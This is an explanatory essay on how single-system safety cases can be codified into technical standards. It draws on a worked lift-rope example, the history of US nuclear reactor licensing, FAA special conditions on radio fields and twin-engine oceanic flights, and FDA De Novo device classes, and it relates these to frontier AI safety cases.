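# How case-by-case safety arguments for AI might harden into technical standards

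## What are a safety case and a technical standard, and how does one become the other?

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator of a nuclear plant or the builder of an air traffic control system typically writes one for a regulator, who then decides whether the system may run. A technical standard is a published document that sets out what a product or process must do or be, specifically enough for someone to check compliance. While a safety case covers one system, a standard applies to every system of a given kind, including ones not yet designed.

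In several branches of engineering, standards grew out of arguments about single designs. Engineers argued for a design on its merits, a regulator accepted the argument, later designers borrowed it, and a committee or an agency then wrote the conclusion down as a requirement. Codification means turning judgements about individual cases into a written requirement for later ones. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have recently begun to write safety cases, and it is an open question how much of the content of these cases should be codified.

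### The parts of a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines a safety case as a structured argument and a body of evidence that together make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for safety in a given application and environment. Writers on AI have since borrowed this definition. The claim is that the system is safe enough. The evidence is whatever the developer can produce to support that claim, such as test results, calculations or records of past service. The argument explains why this evidence, if sound, establishes the claim.

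*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds the scope, meaning the conditions under which the claim holds. It also requires the claim to be about the outcome, so a statement that the design follows the relevant standards, or that the developer ran the best available tests, does not qualify. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade the reader otherwise.

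Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for an AI model shows how the parts fit together. The claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks specific dangerous abilities. The evidence includes capability evaluations (tests of whether a model can do a specified, usually dangerous, task), a report from outside testers, and expert advice on which abilities matter. The scope covers who can use the model and how, and it is limited in time. The developer leaves a margin for about a year of improvements in prompting and in the tools around the model, and once progress has used up that margin, somebody has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for it as a sound case,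 even for near-term systems.

The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that in one published AI example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no reasoning in between. Evidence also needs support. In *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, Bishop, Penny and colleagues (2001) describe draft British rules for air traffic software that required a developer to supply direct evidence about the software and "backing" evidence that the direct evidence was credible. They say testing is convincing only up to roughly 100,000 hours between failures, so the draft asked for a second, independent argument for the most demanding claims.

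Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They describe a safety case as a document that engineers begin at the start of development and maintain until the system is decommissioned. AI safety cases have mostly concerned the decision to deploy a finished model. A standard that codified them in their present form would cover what many safety engineers regard as half of the job.

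### Standards, and what a requirement can fix

Electropedia's *standard* (2013) gives the official definition used by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. A standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". Engineers call this a consensus standard. A committee of industry, government and other experts agrees on the text, and companies can choose whether to follow it.

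Governments also use the word "standard" for law. The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, for example, are American regulations for braking, lighting and occupant protection in cars. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 National Academies study of safety rules in high-hazard industries, distinguishes regulations, which are binding commands, from guidance, which is published advice that nobody has to follow.

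Requirements also differ in what they specify. Bishop and colleagues use the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule specifies a design feature, test or number, such as a rail one metre high along the edge. A goal-based rule specifies the outcome, that nobody falls off, and leaves the landowner to choose how to achieve it and to argue that the method works. A process rule would require the landowner to survey the hazards, write a plan for dealing with them and revise it regularly, whatever the plan contained.

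The National Academies point out that regulators use "performance-based" for two very different things, a numerical limit that a product has to meet and a duty to run a safety management programme. They also observe that rules about process are prescriptive in the ordinary sense, since they order managers to take particular actions. Their own scheme groups safety case regimes with rules about process, because the firm must carry out an analysis. A law that obliges every operator to submit a safety case is a hard rule that leaves open the content of the argument, even though safety cases are often treated as the opposite of rules.

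How binding a requirement is and how much it specifies are separate matters. A voluntary standard can specify the thread on a bolt, while an Act of Parliament can require only reasonable safety. The UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* found that pure versions of either approach are rare. Regulators who set goals often add non-binding guidelines and "safe harbours", which are methods they commit to accepting.

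### Five degrees of hardness

Three forms come between one developer's argument and a law: a precedent, published guidance and a consensus standard. The example of a lift rope can show the whole path. The lift, its builders, its inspectors and all the numbers are invented.

A builder wants to hang a lift from a single rope. The heaviest static load on the rope is 10 kilonewtons, about the weight of a small car, and a new rope breaks at 100. The builder argues that this tenfold margin is enough. Wear can remove up to half the rope's strength before the monthly inspection catches it, and an emergency stop at this lift's modest speed can double the pull. That leaves a margin of 10 × ½ ÷ 2 = 2.5, which the builder considers ample for a bad batch of wire or an overcrowded car. The inspector checks the reasoning and approves the lift. The process took both sides several weeks of expert time, and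 the argument applies only to this lift, so other builders don't have to follow it.

A second builder reads the approval and writes that its rope, too, holds ten times its load. This creates a precedent, although nobody has written a rule. A third builder may still propose a margin of six, but would have to reopen a question that the inspector regards as settled. Regulators sometimes officially recognise such practices. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), allows inspectors to recognise unwritten practice as good practice if it is well defined and an industry has adopted it.

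After enough of these applications, the inspectorate publishes guidance saying that it will normally accept a rope that holds ten times its load. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, states in its guides that compliance is not required and that it will accept other methods if they support the findings it needs for a licence. But according to the NRC, an applicant who uses its guides saves staff effort and gets a simpler approval, so one who departs from them should presumably expect a slower and more expensive process. HSE asks anyone who departs from good practice for assurance that the risks are no greater. HSE's Approved Codes of Practice have more legal force. If prosecutors prove that a company did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the company at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way.

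Guidance can also become binding for one company at a time. According to the NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers*, compliance with a guide becomes compulsory when the agency makes it a condition of a licence, as it often does for firms that handle nuclear materials. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *On the Same (Nuclear) Pages* explains that a guide also becomes a requirement for a reactor plant once the owner commits to following it as the way to meet a regulation.

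In the lift example, a standards committee of builders, rope makers, inspectors and a few academics then agrees that every suspension rope shall hold at least ten times its load. A builder can legally ignore this consensus standard, but mainly risks losing customers who want to see a certificate. The pressure to comply grows when regulators rely on the standard. HSE may recognise standards from bodies such as ISO and IEC as good practice, and the NRC has frequently endorsed industry standards as acceptable ways to comply. The number is also harder to change now, because the committee has to reach agreement again, whereas the inspectorate could have revised its note alone.

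Finally, the government issues a regulation requiring every lift to meet the committee's standard. American agencies do this through incorporation by reference. An agency cites the private document in its rule, and the document then has the force of law, as if the agency had printed it in full in the Federal Register, the official journal of US regulations. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference Handbook* (2023) says this is efficient and saves taxpayers money, because the agency can use an existing text instead of writing its own. The lift of the builder who prefers a margin of six is now illegal without an exemption or an amendment to the regulation, even if the argument for it is good.

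Industries do not always move through these forms in order. A committee may publish a standard before the regulator has issued any guidance, and a British approved code carries more legal weight than a consensus standard does on its own.

### What the tenfold rule gains and what it drops

With a standard, an inspector can check a rope by dividing one number on a certificate by another. Every builder faces the same test and can tell whether a rope will pass before buying it. A small firm with no engineer able to write a safety case can still install a safe lift. Buhl and colleagues see these advantages in specific rules generally: outsiders can scrutinise them, regulators can enforce them consistently, and compliance often costs the developer less.

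The rule leaves out the rationale, which explains why meeting the requirement makes the lift safe. A margin of ten was enough because the original lift was slow and inspected monthly, but neither condition is in the rule. Suppose another builder installs a fast lift in a tower whose owner inspects the rope once a year. Wear now takes three quarters of the rope's strength before anyone notices, and an emergency stop multiplies the pull by four. The margin falls to 10 × ¼ ÷ 4, or about 0.6, so the rope can snap even though the lift complies. The rule can also forbid a safe lift. A slow goods lift with weekly inspections might lose only a fifth of its rope strength, and a sudden stop might raise the pull by only a fifth. If it started with a margin of six, it would keep 6 × 0.8 ÷ 1.2 = 4, which is safer than the original lift.

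Real lift codes have had a milder version of this trouble. The European standard EN 81-20:2014 defines a rope's safety factor as its minimum breaking load divided by the greatest force in it when the full car is at the lowest landing. In most lifts, the force is greatest there. *On the Safety Factor of Suspension Ropes*, by Shen, Shen and colleagues, analyses a design in which the ropes meet the car at an angle that changes as the car travels. The tension can then be higher at another landing, so the safety factor can meet the required minimum at the lowest landing but not further up. The paper proposes replacing "lowest landing" with "worst position" in the definition.

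A code can include some of these conditions. The formula in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Factors of Safety for Suspension Wire Ropes* uses the maximum static load with the car at any position in the shaft, and the minimum factor varies with the speed of the rope. A careful drafter can therefore reduce the loss, but the rule becomes longer and slower to check. The drafter also has to know which assumptions mattered, and neither formula has a term for wear or for the interval between inspections. HSE addresses the problem by recognising good practice only in a form that clearly defines the circumstances where it is relevant. It warns that following the practice may not satisfy the law in high-hazard situations that fall partly outside those circumstances.

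### Why the question arises for frontier AI

AI developers are beginning to adopt safety cases, and governments are taking steps towards standards. Google DeepMind (2025) committed to making models with certain dangerous capabilities generally available only after a corporate governance body had approved a safety case. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practices behind them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that explain how they take account of national and international standards. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices in applying the law to matter well beyond California. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*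 (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute set out to develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but said it did not wish to mandate them. A month later, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed safety evidence before release and independent checks on companies' safety claims among the gaps in British regulation. Some researchers have proposed turning AI safety arguments directly into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues reject the idea, arguing that a safety case is a changing document about one system in one context and that a fixed rule would remove the flexibility that justifies having one.

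## How did American reactor licensing turn individual judgements into rules?

The United States began licensing commercial nuclear reactors in the 1950s with few written rules about their design. By the end of 1975 it had a layered body of regulations, guides and instructions to reviewers. For most of that time, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was legally required both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975. Many of the AEC's internal papers survive, and they show how individual requirements changed from one draft to the next.

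### Licensing by hazard report

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a utility needed a permit to build a plant and later a licence to operate it, so construction could start before all the technical questions had been answered. A trade union challenged this arrangement, but according to *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, the Supreme Court upheld the AEC's authority to issue construction permits before the agency had made a conclusive finding on safety.

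*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes the licensing process as it stood in 1964. The utility met AEC staff informally to discuss possible sites, then filed a "preliminary hazards summary report". This report was in effect a safety case for one plant on one site. The staff examined the site, the design methods, the containment building and the safety systems, and looked for "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without threatening public health. They usually found gaps, which they resolved in conferences with the utility and the reactor manufacturer. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a body of 15 experts from outside the agency, reviewed the same application independently. A three-member board then held a public hearing, and the commissioners could review its decision.

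According to Walker, the AEC worked case by case because reactor technology was changing so fast that general guidelines seemed pointless and perhaps counterproductive. Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, describe a persistent effort to protect the public without inflexible rules that would hold back the industry. Until 1961, the agency even judged the suitability of sites case by case, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*.

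The drawback was that applicants could not tell what the AEC would ask of them. *Creation of licensing criteria accelerates*, an article from the consulting firm NUS in the trade magazine *Electrical World*, reports that early guidance came from direct communication and from what "the last applicant had been through". Walker quotes an observer who compared a utility seeking a permit to a rider starting a cross-country race on a foggy night, over a course the rider had never seen.

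### Who wanted written criteria

A dispute over Oyster Creek, a plant in New Jersey, was one source of pressure for written guidance. In December 1964 its licensing board ruled that the utility had not supplied enough data to show that the reactor could run safely at full design power, and gave it six months to produce more. The AEC's staff and the ACRS had found the application satisfactory. General Electric, which was building the plant, complained that the board had changed the ground rules. The commissioners upheld the board in May 1965, but suggested that more detailed guidance on what an application should contain would ease the problem. Their staff had already started drafting some.

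The larger push came from people close to the industry. In January 1965 the AEC appointed a seven-member Regulatory Review Panel to study licensing. According to Walker, one member was an MIT professor and the rest were senior employees of nuclear utilities and vendors or consultants to them. The panel's *Report to the Atomic Energy Commission* (1965) estimated that a utility needed about a year, at best, to get from its decision to build to its construction permit. Writing the hazards report took nearly four months, the reviews took another four, and the hearing and issuing the permit took four and a half. A utility therefore had to choose a nuclear plant a year earlier than a coal or oil plant, which put nuclear power at a disadvantage. The panel wanted to cut the year to about six months. Its members also feared that the regulatory staff would soon number in the thousands if it grew in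 step with the number of reactors.

A key part of the panel's remedy was a set of minimum criteria and standards for plants. The panel expected these to make licensing faster and more predictable and, Walker reports, to limit "harassment" by intervenors, the people and groups who formally opposed a licence. It had "every confidence" that the existing process was protecting the public, so safety was not its reason for seeking change.

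The panel was right about the workload. Congress's audit office, the GAO, later found that the AEC received an average of 4.3 applications a year in fiscal years 1960 to 1965 and 18.3 a year in the next six years.

### Six years of drafts

The AEC called its new rules the General Design Criteria. They went through four main versions.

| Date | Form | Criteria | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1965 | Staff draft | 33 | For discussion with the ACRS |
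| 22 November 1965 | Press release | 27 | Interim guidance, open to comment |
| 11 July 1967 | Federal Register notice | 70 | Proposed guidance for all types of power reactor |
| February 1971 | Regulation | 55 | Minimum requirements for water-cooled plants, guidance for others |

The early criteria were mostly goal-based. The first one in the staff draft required a plant's structures and equipment to withstand the worst earthquakes, floods and winds that designers expected at the site, but did not specify how. Some ACRS members thought the criteria premature, and others saw them as little more than platitudes.

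Twenty-two people and organisations commented on the press release, including the governor of New Jersey and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme. The staff summarised the responses in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Proposed Amendment to 10 CFR 50* (1967). Nobody objected to having general criteria, but some commenters wanted the criteria to state only objectives, while others wanted more detail. Walker reports that by July 1966 the staff were informally applying the draft criteria to new applications, almost five years before the text had any legal force.

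The 1967 version was much longer. According to Walker, the staff made major revisions because of new worries about larger reactors. Engineers had begun to fear that the steel vessel around the core might fail, or that a melting core might break through the containment building, and many of the added criteria dealt with those accidents. The AEC told the public in its notice that the criteria "would not add any new requirements" and would only describe the existing ones more clearly. That explanation is hard to accept in full, and some companies also suspected that the new text would impose extra requirements on them.

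The 1967 criteria were still formally advice, and an applicant could add to them or leave some out as the case required. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also wrote that applicants should justify any departures. Every applicant also had to submit "principal design criteria" for its own plant, using the general ones as a guide. Once the AEC accepted these, they became part of the construction permit, so a utility that had copied the guidance into its application was bound to follow it.

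The decisive change of wording came in the next draft. In a paper included in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) staff told the commissioners that the earlier proposal would have given "guidance" for all types of nuclear plant, whereas the new one would set "minimum requirements" for water-cooled plants. As the staff recommended, the final regulation, the AEC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar in design and location to ones that already had construction permits. For other reactor types the criteria remained guidance, which later caused trouble for their designers.

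The AEC thus made the text binding only for water-cooled plants, the kind it had already licensed many times. It still expected that some of these plants would not need to meet every criterion and that others would need additional ones, and it told applicants to identify and justify their departures.

In the adoption notice, the AEC also explained that it had left out some requirements because they were not yet "sufficiently developed and uniformly applied in the licensing process." Before a requirement could become a rule, reviewers had to have worked out an answer and be giving the same one to different applicants. One of the omitted requirements concerned how to guard against a single underlying fault that disables several backup systems at once. Applicants still had to deal with these matters in their own designs, so the case-by-case method survived for the problems that engineers understood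 least. The staff also dropped a criterion on sabotage after industry officials objected that nobody really knew what an adequate design against it would need.

### What bargaining did to the content

Twenty-one organisations and individuals commented on the 1967 notice. In the paper released by the NRC, the staff described the general reaction as favourable and most of the comments as suggestions about language. Walker, however, judges the response distinctly more antagonistic than the one in 1965. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, and Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, each proposed changes to 68 of the 70 criteria. Walker agrees that the companies mostly argued about terms and interpretation, but a small change in the wording of a requirement can decide what a company has to build.

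The rule on emergency core cooling is one example. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its normal cooling water, an emergency system has to supply more before the fuel overheats. The 1967 text called for two separate systems, each able to provide abundant cooling alone. Commenters said two independent systems were unnecessary, and the staff rewrote the criterion to accept one system with enough redundancy, meaning duplicate parts that can take over when others fail. The staff also showed an interim version to an American Nuclear Society committee that was drafting its own criteria, and the committee asked only for minor changes.

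The two versions give different protection. With two fully independent systems, a plant keeps its cooling if either one fails for any reason. A single system with spare pumps and valves survives the loss of a pump, but may not survive a fault in something the pumps share. How much redundancy is required therefore matters a great deal, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) admitted in the regulation that it had not yet defined the minimum. An inspector could have checked a two-system requirement by counting the systems, whereas the adopted text called for an engineering judgement about each plant, at least until the AEC wrote a separate, far more detailed rule on emergency cooling in 1974.

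The other example concerns brittle fracture. Steel that bends when warm can crack suddenly when cold, and years of radiation raise the temperature below which this can happen. The 1967 criterion specified how far above that temperature the metal around the reactor's coolant had to stay. Commenters called the requirements too specific and asked the AEC to delete the whole criterion. The staff kept it but reworded it in general terms and removed every numerical margin. They noted in their paper that the major reactor manufacturers, which had opposed the criterion, then supported it.

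Bargaining had removed the numbers from the general criteria, but the AEC still needed a way to decide how tough reactor steel had to be. By the time the GAO reviewed the licensing process in 1971, the AEC had started to restore the detail by proposing separate regulations on the fracture toughness of reactor materials.

The companies did not win every argument. They wanted meeting the applicable industry codes to be sufficient, without having to show that the codes themselves were good enough. The staff relaxed the wording but still made applicants evaluate the codes, because many codes were new and had stayed in trial use for long periods. The staff initially thought one power line from outside the plant was enough, but the ACRS persuaded them to require two. The industry won the right to run both lines along the same route, though.

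Stephen Hanauer, an ACRS member, called the 1967 version "pious platitudes" that would bring "no quantum jump in safety", though he saw no great harm in publishing it.

### The optional layers underneath

The general criteria left most of reviewers' and applicants' practical questions unanswered. Industry representatives told the GAO that the criteria were too vague, and the auditors pointed out that the regulations did not explain how to decide whether a plant met the criteria. The AEC addressed these questions in several kinds of document that were more detailed but had less legal force.

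The branch technical positions were the least formal. The AEC divided its reviewers into branches by subject, and a branch would write down the approach it had come to accept. According to *Creation of licensing criteria accelerates*, these positions varied by branch and did not go through any uniform review.

In November 1970 the AEC began to publish safety guides, which described acceptable solutions to problems when it was not ready to require a particular solution. A year later it had issued 18. The official responsible told the GAO that applicants needed 66 more, along with about 30 guides on what information to submit and thousands of codes, standards and criteria. In 1972 the AEC started a standardised series, the regulatory guides, which the NRC still uses. Their number grew rapidly.

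The Standard Review Plan was meant for the AEC's own reviewers. In November 1971 the agency had 51 project leaders handling applications and no manual for them. Industry representatives complained that the depth of a review depended on which project leader was in charge. A branch chief had proposed a handbook several years earlier, but his managers told him to compile it when he had time, and he never did. In October 1969 the licensing division decided to write a standard plan that would record the basis for accepting each safety-related part of a plant. Two years later only one person had worked on it, alongside other duties.

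The head of the division attributed part of the delay, in a memorandum, to the work of "documenting ad hoc precedents established on plants already reviewed and approved". Reviewers had been making decisions for years without writing down their reasons, and someone now had to reconstruct them. As a stopgap, the division assembled a notebook of checklists, but the GAO found that some project leaders had never heard of it and that none used all of it. Staff finished the last part of the plan itself in July 1975, and the NRC issued the complete set that December.

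None of this advice was compulsory, but the NUS article reports that departing from the guides, which were officially only "suggested", had "historically proved very difficult". The article's abstract gives no reason, but the GAO's description of the process suggests one. Reviewers sent each applicant several rounds of written questions, and the first round could run to 177 questions. Reviewers took about five and a half months to send that round, and in the four cases the auditors studied in detail, the applicants took about three more months to answer. If a method came from a guide, the reviewer already had a documented basis for approving it. An unfamiliar method probably meant more questions, so a company could find it cheaper to follow advice it disagreed with than to persuade the reviewers to accept another method.

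The guides seem to have acquired this power gradually. In 1971 the GAO found that applicants were ignoring some of the AEC's guidance, and the head of the licensing division gave this as one reason for not writing more. The advice probably became harder to ignore as the guides multiplied and the review plan gave reviewers a common basis for their decisions.

Binding regulations limited argument more directly. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, describes the public part of a safety review as essentially a checklist of regulations. Except in very unusual circumstances, nobody could challenge a regulation during the licensing of one plant. They had to do so in the separate proceeding in which the agency made the rule. The resulting rule then applied to all later plants and sometimes to already licensed ones.

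### Licensing did not get faster

The review panel had hoped to cut the time needed to get a permit to six months. But the GAO found that the staff's technical review alone, up to its report to the ACRS, took an average of 7.0 months for construction permits issued in fiscal year 1967 and 14.0 months for those issued in 1971. Throughout those years, the AEC was drafting the General Design Criteria and using them informally. The NUS article, written after the Standard Review Plan came out, concluded that standardisation was achievable but that licensing times had not become shorter as promised.

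Too much else was changing for these figures to show that written criteria slowed licensing. Walker estimates that between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent. Plants were also larger and more complex, and more of them faced organised opposition. The NUS article attributed delays to federal, state and local authorities reviewing the same questions. Cohen, who studied 116 reactors, found the longest delays where opponents contested the AEC's regulations on safety in an emergency. These cases took longer even though licensing boards, which had no power to change the regulations, consistently refused to consider the objections.

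The most convincing explanation comes from inside the AEC. In 1968 an official compiled the questions that reviewers had asked about 16 reactors of one type, hoping that later applicants could answer them in advance. He found that reviewers' lists of questions were getting longer. He wrote that either applicants were not learning from earlier cases or the staff's requests were "a moving target", driven by design changes and new safety concerns. Written criteria could save time on questions that reviewers had already settled, but reviewers kept having new questions about the new reactors.

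The AEC also had trouble finding people to write the rules. It had set up a Division of Reactor Standards in 1967 to do this, but in fiscal year 1971 the division's professional staff spent only 20 percent of their time on standards, criteria and guides. They spent much of the rest helping to review individual applications, which senior managers had given priority.

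## What official routes turn one approval into a rule for the next applicant?

The AEC drafted its criteria alongside its reviews, with no fixed link between approving a plant and writing a requirement. For some regulators, the law provides such a link. The American aviation regulator writes a rule for a single aircraft and may later extend it to all aircraft. The American medical device regulator writes a rule for a class of devices when it approves the first one. European railway law lets an applicant rely on a system that is already in service, without a new rule.

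### Aviation: a regulation for one design

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs against published airworthiness standards. When those standards are inadequate or inappropriate because of a "novel or unusual design feature", the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) directs the FAA to prescribe "special conditions". Another section of the code, *What is a special condition?* (2011), defines a special condition as a regulation that applies to a particular aircraft design. It is as binding as any other airworthiness rule, but no other manufacturer has to follow it.

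FAA staff and the applicant first work through the problem in an "issue paper", which records each side's position and the resolution. The FAA then drafts a condition intended to give the same level of safety as the existing standards, and usually publishes it for comment. *What public comment procedures does the FAA follow for Special Conditions?* allows the agency to skip the advance comment period if waiting would significantly delay delivery of the aircraft, or if the public has already had a chance to comment on much the same text. The second exception makes later copies of a condition quicker to issue than the original.

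### Radio fields, 1986 to 2007

Radar, radio and television transmitters produce fields that can disturb electronics. In the late 1970s, manufacturers began proposing civil aircraft whose controls, displays and engines depended on electronics. The general standards for aircraft equipment had no specific requirements for this hazard. According to the FAA's *High-Intensity Radiated Fields (HIRF) Protection for Aircraft Electrical and Electronic Systems* (2006), the agency therefore imposed special conditions on applicants from 1986 onward.

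The conditions were short and repetitive. In a 1995 condition for a modified Cessna 550, the FAA required the builder to design and install every system with a critical function so that these fields would not impair it. The agency had taken the text from earlier conditions "without substantive change". Applicants could test against the field strengths listed in the condition or at 100 volts per metre on a laboratory bench, whichever was lower.

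Work on a general rule began almost immediately but took two decades. In 1987 the FAA hired a Defense Department centre to work out what fields an aircraft might encounter. A year later the FAA and its European counterpart asked two engineering bodies to write guidance. In the early 1990s the two regulators decided they needed to agree on the requirements before either adopted a rule, and the FAA set up a joint working group in 1992. The group agreed on field strengths in November 1997. The FAA published its proposal in February 2006 and the final rule in August 2007.

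In April 1990 an airship flew through the beam of a Voice of America antenna, lost power in both engines and hit trees during a forced landing in North Carolina. The National Transportation Safety Board listed the lack of certification standards for airships as a factor. The FAA ordered a modified ignition unit for that model, but the general rule did not come until 17 years later.

The field strengths came from a survey of real transmitters that no single applicant would have had much reason to carry out for one aircraft. Navy engineers divided the spectrum from 10 kilohertz to 40 gigahertz into 17 bands and listed the 25 most powerful American transmitters in each. They picked the five with the highest peak power and the five with the highest average power, checked that these were operating, and replaced any that stood in airspace closed to ordinary traffic. For each band they calculated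 the strongest field an aircraft could meet at a set minimum distance. European governments did similar work, and the group took the higher value in each band.

The FAA's *High-Intensity Radiated Fields (HIRF) Protection for Aircraft Electrical and Electronic Systems* (2007) requires any system whose failure would prevent safe flight and landing to keep performing its critical function in the strongest fields an aircraft could encounter in its working life. Weaker fields, typical of the airspace around airports, must not affect the system at all. Helicopters face a harsher test because they may fly closer to transmitters. Less critical equipment must pass laboratory tests.

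The rule was stricter than the special conditions it replaced. A study for the FAA estimated that, compared with those conditions, it would cut the risk of accidents from radio fields by a factor of 3.5 for smaller aircraft. Equipment makers objected to retesting products that already had a good service record. For five years, the FAA let them keep installing equipment approved under a special condition issued before December 2007, if they had the original test data and had made no design changes that mattered. The FAA also said that it would generally stop issuing these conditions. Its *Special Conditions* (2007) for the Cessna 650 had come out ten days before the rule. They were number 361 in the series for large aircraft, which covers all subjects, not only radio fields.

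The rule still required some judgement about individual aircraft. Thielert, an engine maker, complained that European regulators had classed a failure of its engine as major or hazardous, while the FAA treated it as catastrophic and so demanded more expensive tests on a complete aircraft. The FAA replied that the rule only set the tests for each level of severity. The applicant and the agency still had to agree on how severe a given failure would be.

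### Twin-engine aircraft over oceans, 1977 to 2007

The FAA at first handled long flights by twin-engine aircraft without special conditions, because an existing rule allowed exceptions. Airlines had to keep these aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport, at single-engine speed, unless the FAA authorised otherwise. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), it first allowed more, 75 minutes in the Caribbean, in 1977. In June 1985 it published an advisory circular explaining how airlines could get permission for 120 minutes. Chiles (2007), in *ETOPS Redefined*, credits the circular with opening up the North Atlantic. A 1988 revision raised the limit to 180 minutes.

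The circulars were guidance, but an airline had no other obvious way to get the permission it wanted. For approval, the manufacturer first had to show that the aircraft's systems could support a long diversion, for example with at least three independent electrical generators and a cargo fire suppression system that would outlast the diversion by 15 minutes. The manufacturer also had to produce a service record, normally of at least 250,000 engine-hours, and fix the causes of past engine shutdowns. The airline then had to show that it could maintain and fly the aircraft well enough. It normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before it could go to 180.

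The permitted distance depended on how often engines failed. For 120 minutes, the FAA accepted about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, while for 180 minutes it wanted 0.02 or fewer. If engines fail independently and at a steady rate, the stricter target more than offsets the extra hour of flying. The chance that the remaining engine stops is 2 × 0.00005, or 1 in 10,000, during a two-hour diversion at the first rate, and 3 × 0.00002, or about 1 in 17,000, during a three-hour diversion at the second.

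Boeing's 777 did not fit this scheme because a new aircraft has no service record, so the FAA created another route for it. Boeing had to show that it had eliminated the design flaws of earlier aircraft, carry out more demanding ground and flight tests, and run a system for reporting and fixing problems before and after certification. The FAA issued these requirements in 1994 as special conditions for the 777, not as a circular.

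American airlines' use of these flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. During the 1990s the FAA concluded that it could no longer run such a large programme as a special authorisation. Airlines also wanted to go beyond 180 minutes. In June 2000 the agency asked an advisory committee to codify the existing practice, and a working group of more than 50 people from airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions, regulators and accident victims' families spent two years on a draft. The FAA published it largely unchanged in 2003 and issued the final rule in January 2007.

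The committee broadened the circulars when it turned them into law, because many reasons for diverting, such as a fire, a medical emergency or a loss of cabin pressure, have nothing to do with the number of engines. Boeing had counted 73 losses of cabin pressure at cruising height between 1980 and 2000, 33 of them on aircraft with more than two engines. The new rule therefore also covered passenger aircraft with three or four engines on routes more than 180 minutes from an airport. Their operators protested that 35 years of experience had shown such rules to be unnecessary. The FAA kept the requirement to plan for diversions but dropped the special maintenance programme for these aircraft, saying that it had "accepted the safety case" that their engines were reliable and numerous enough. It exempted cargo aircraft with more than two engines from most of the rule because it could not justify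 the cost.

I think the extension to larger aircraft is the best argument for codification in this history, because no airline applying for its own twin-engine route had a reason to raise the issue.

### The cost of repeating a special condition

The FAA began writing special conditions on cybersecurity with the Boeing 787, and it issued 68 of them between 2013 and 2022, according to its *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024). On average, each took about 170 hours of staff time and cost the agency $13,498. The total was roughly $92,000 a year, a small sum for a national regulator, although the FAA had no figures for what applicants spent. Cost was one reason the FAA wanted a general rule. The weightier reason seems to be that repeated conditions could lead to criteria that differed from one project to the next and from those of foreign regulators.

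Even so, the FAA has been slow to adopt a general rule. An advisory committee took up the subject in 2014, and its working group made unanimous recommendations in 2016. European regulators adopted their version in 2020, and the FAA proposed its own in August 2024. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported on 1 June 2026 that the FAA had not sent a final rule to the White House for approval. That day, the FAA (2026) published another special condition, for Boeing 757s that Honeywell was modifying.

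Some conditions pass from one aircraft to the next in this way for a generation. Most of the conditions the FAA proposed for the Boeing 787-8 in *Airworthiness standards* were identical or nearly identical to those for the older 777. Officials had drafted a general rule to cover some of them but never finished it.

### Medical devices: the first approval creates the class

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices need only general controls, such as good manufacturing practice. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device. Class III devices go through the most demanding individual review. The maker of a class II device can usually avoid that review by showing that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. A device with no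 predicate falls into class III automatically, even if its risks are modest.

Congress created the De Novo route in 1997 for new kinds of medical device. The maker describes the device, its risks and the measures that would control them. If the FDA agrees that general and special controls would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, it issues an order that lets the maker sell the device and creates a new device class. The controls for that class bind every later device in it. Competitors can then use the original device as a predicate.

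IDx-DR, an AI system, went through this process in 2018. It analyses photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the eye that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised it only for adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. The supporting trial included 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified about 87 percent of those with more than mild retinopathy and about 90 percent of those without it. The company's request was dated 12 January, and the FDA granted it on 11 April.

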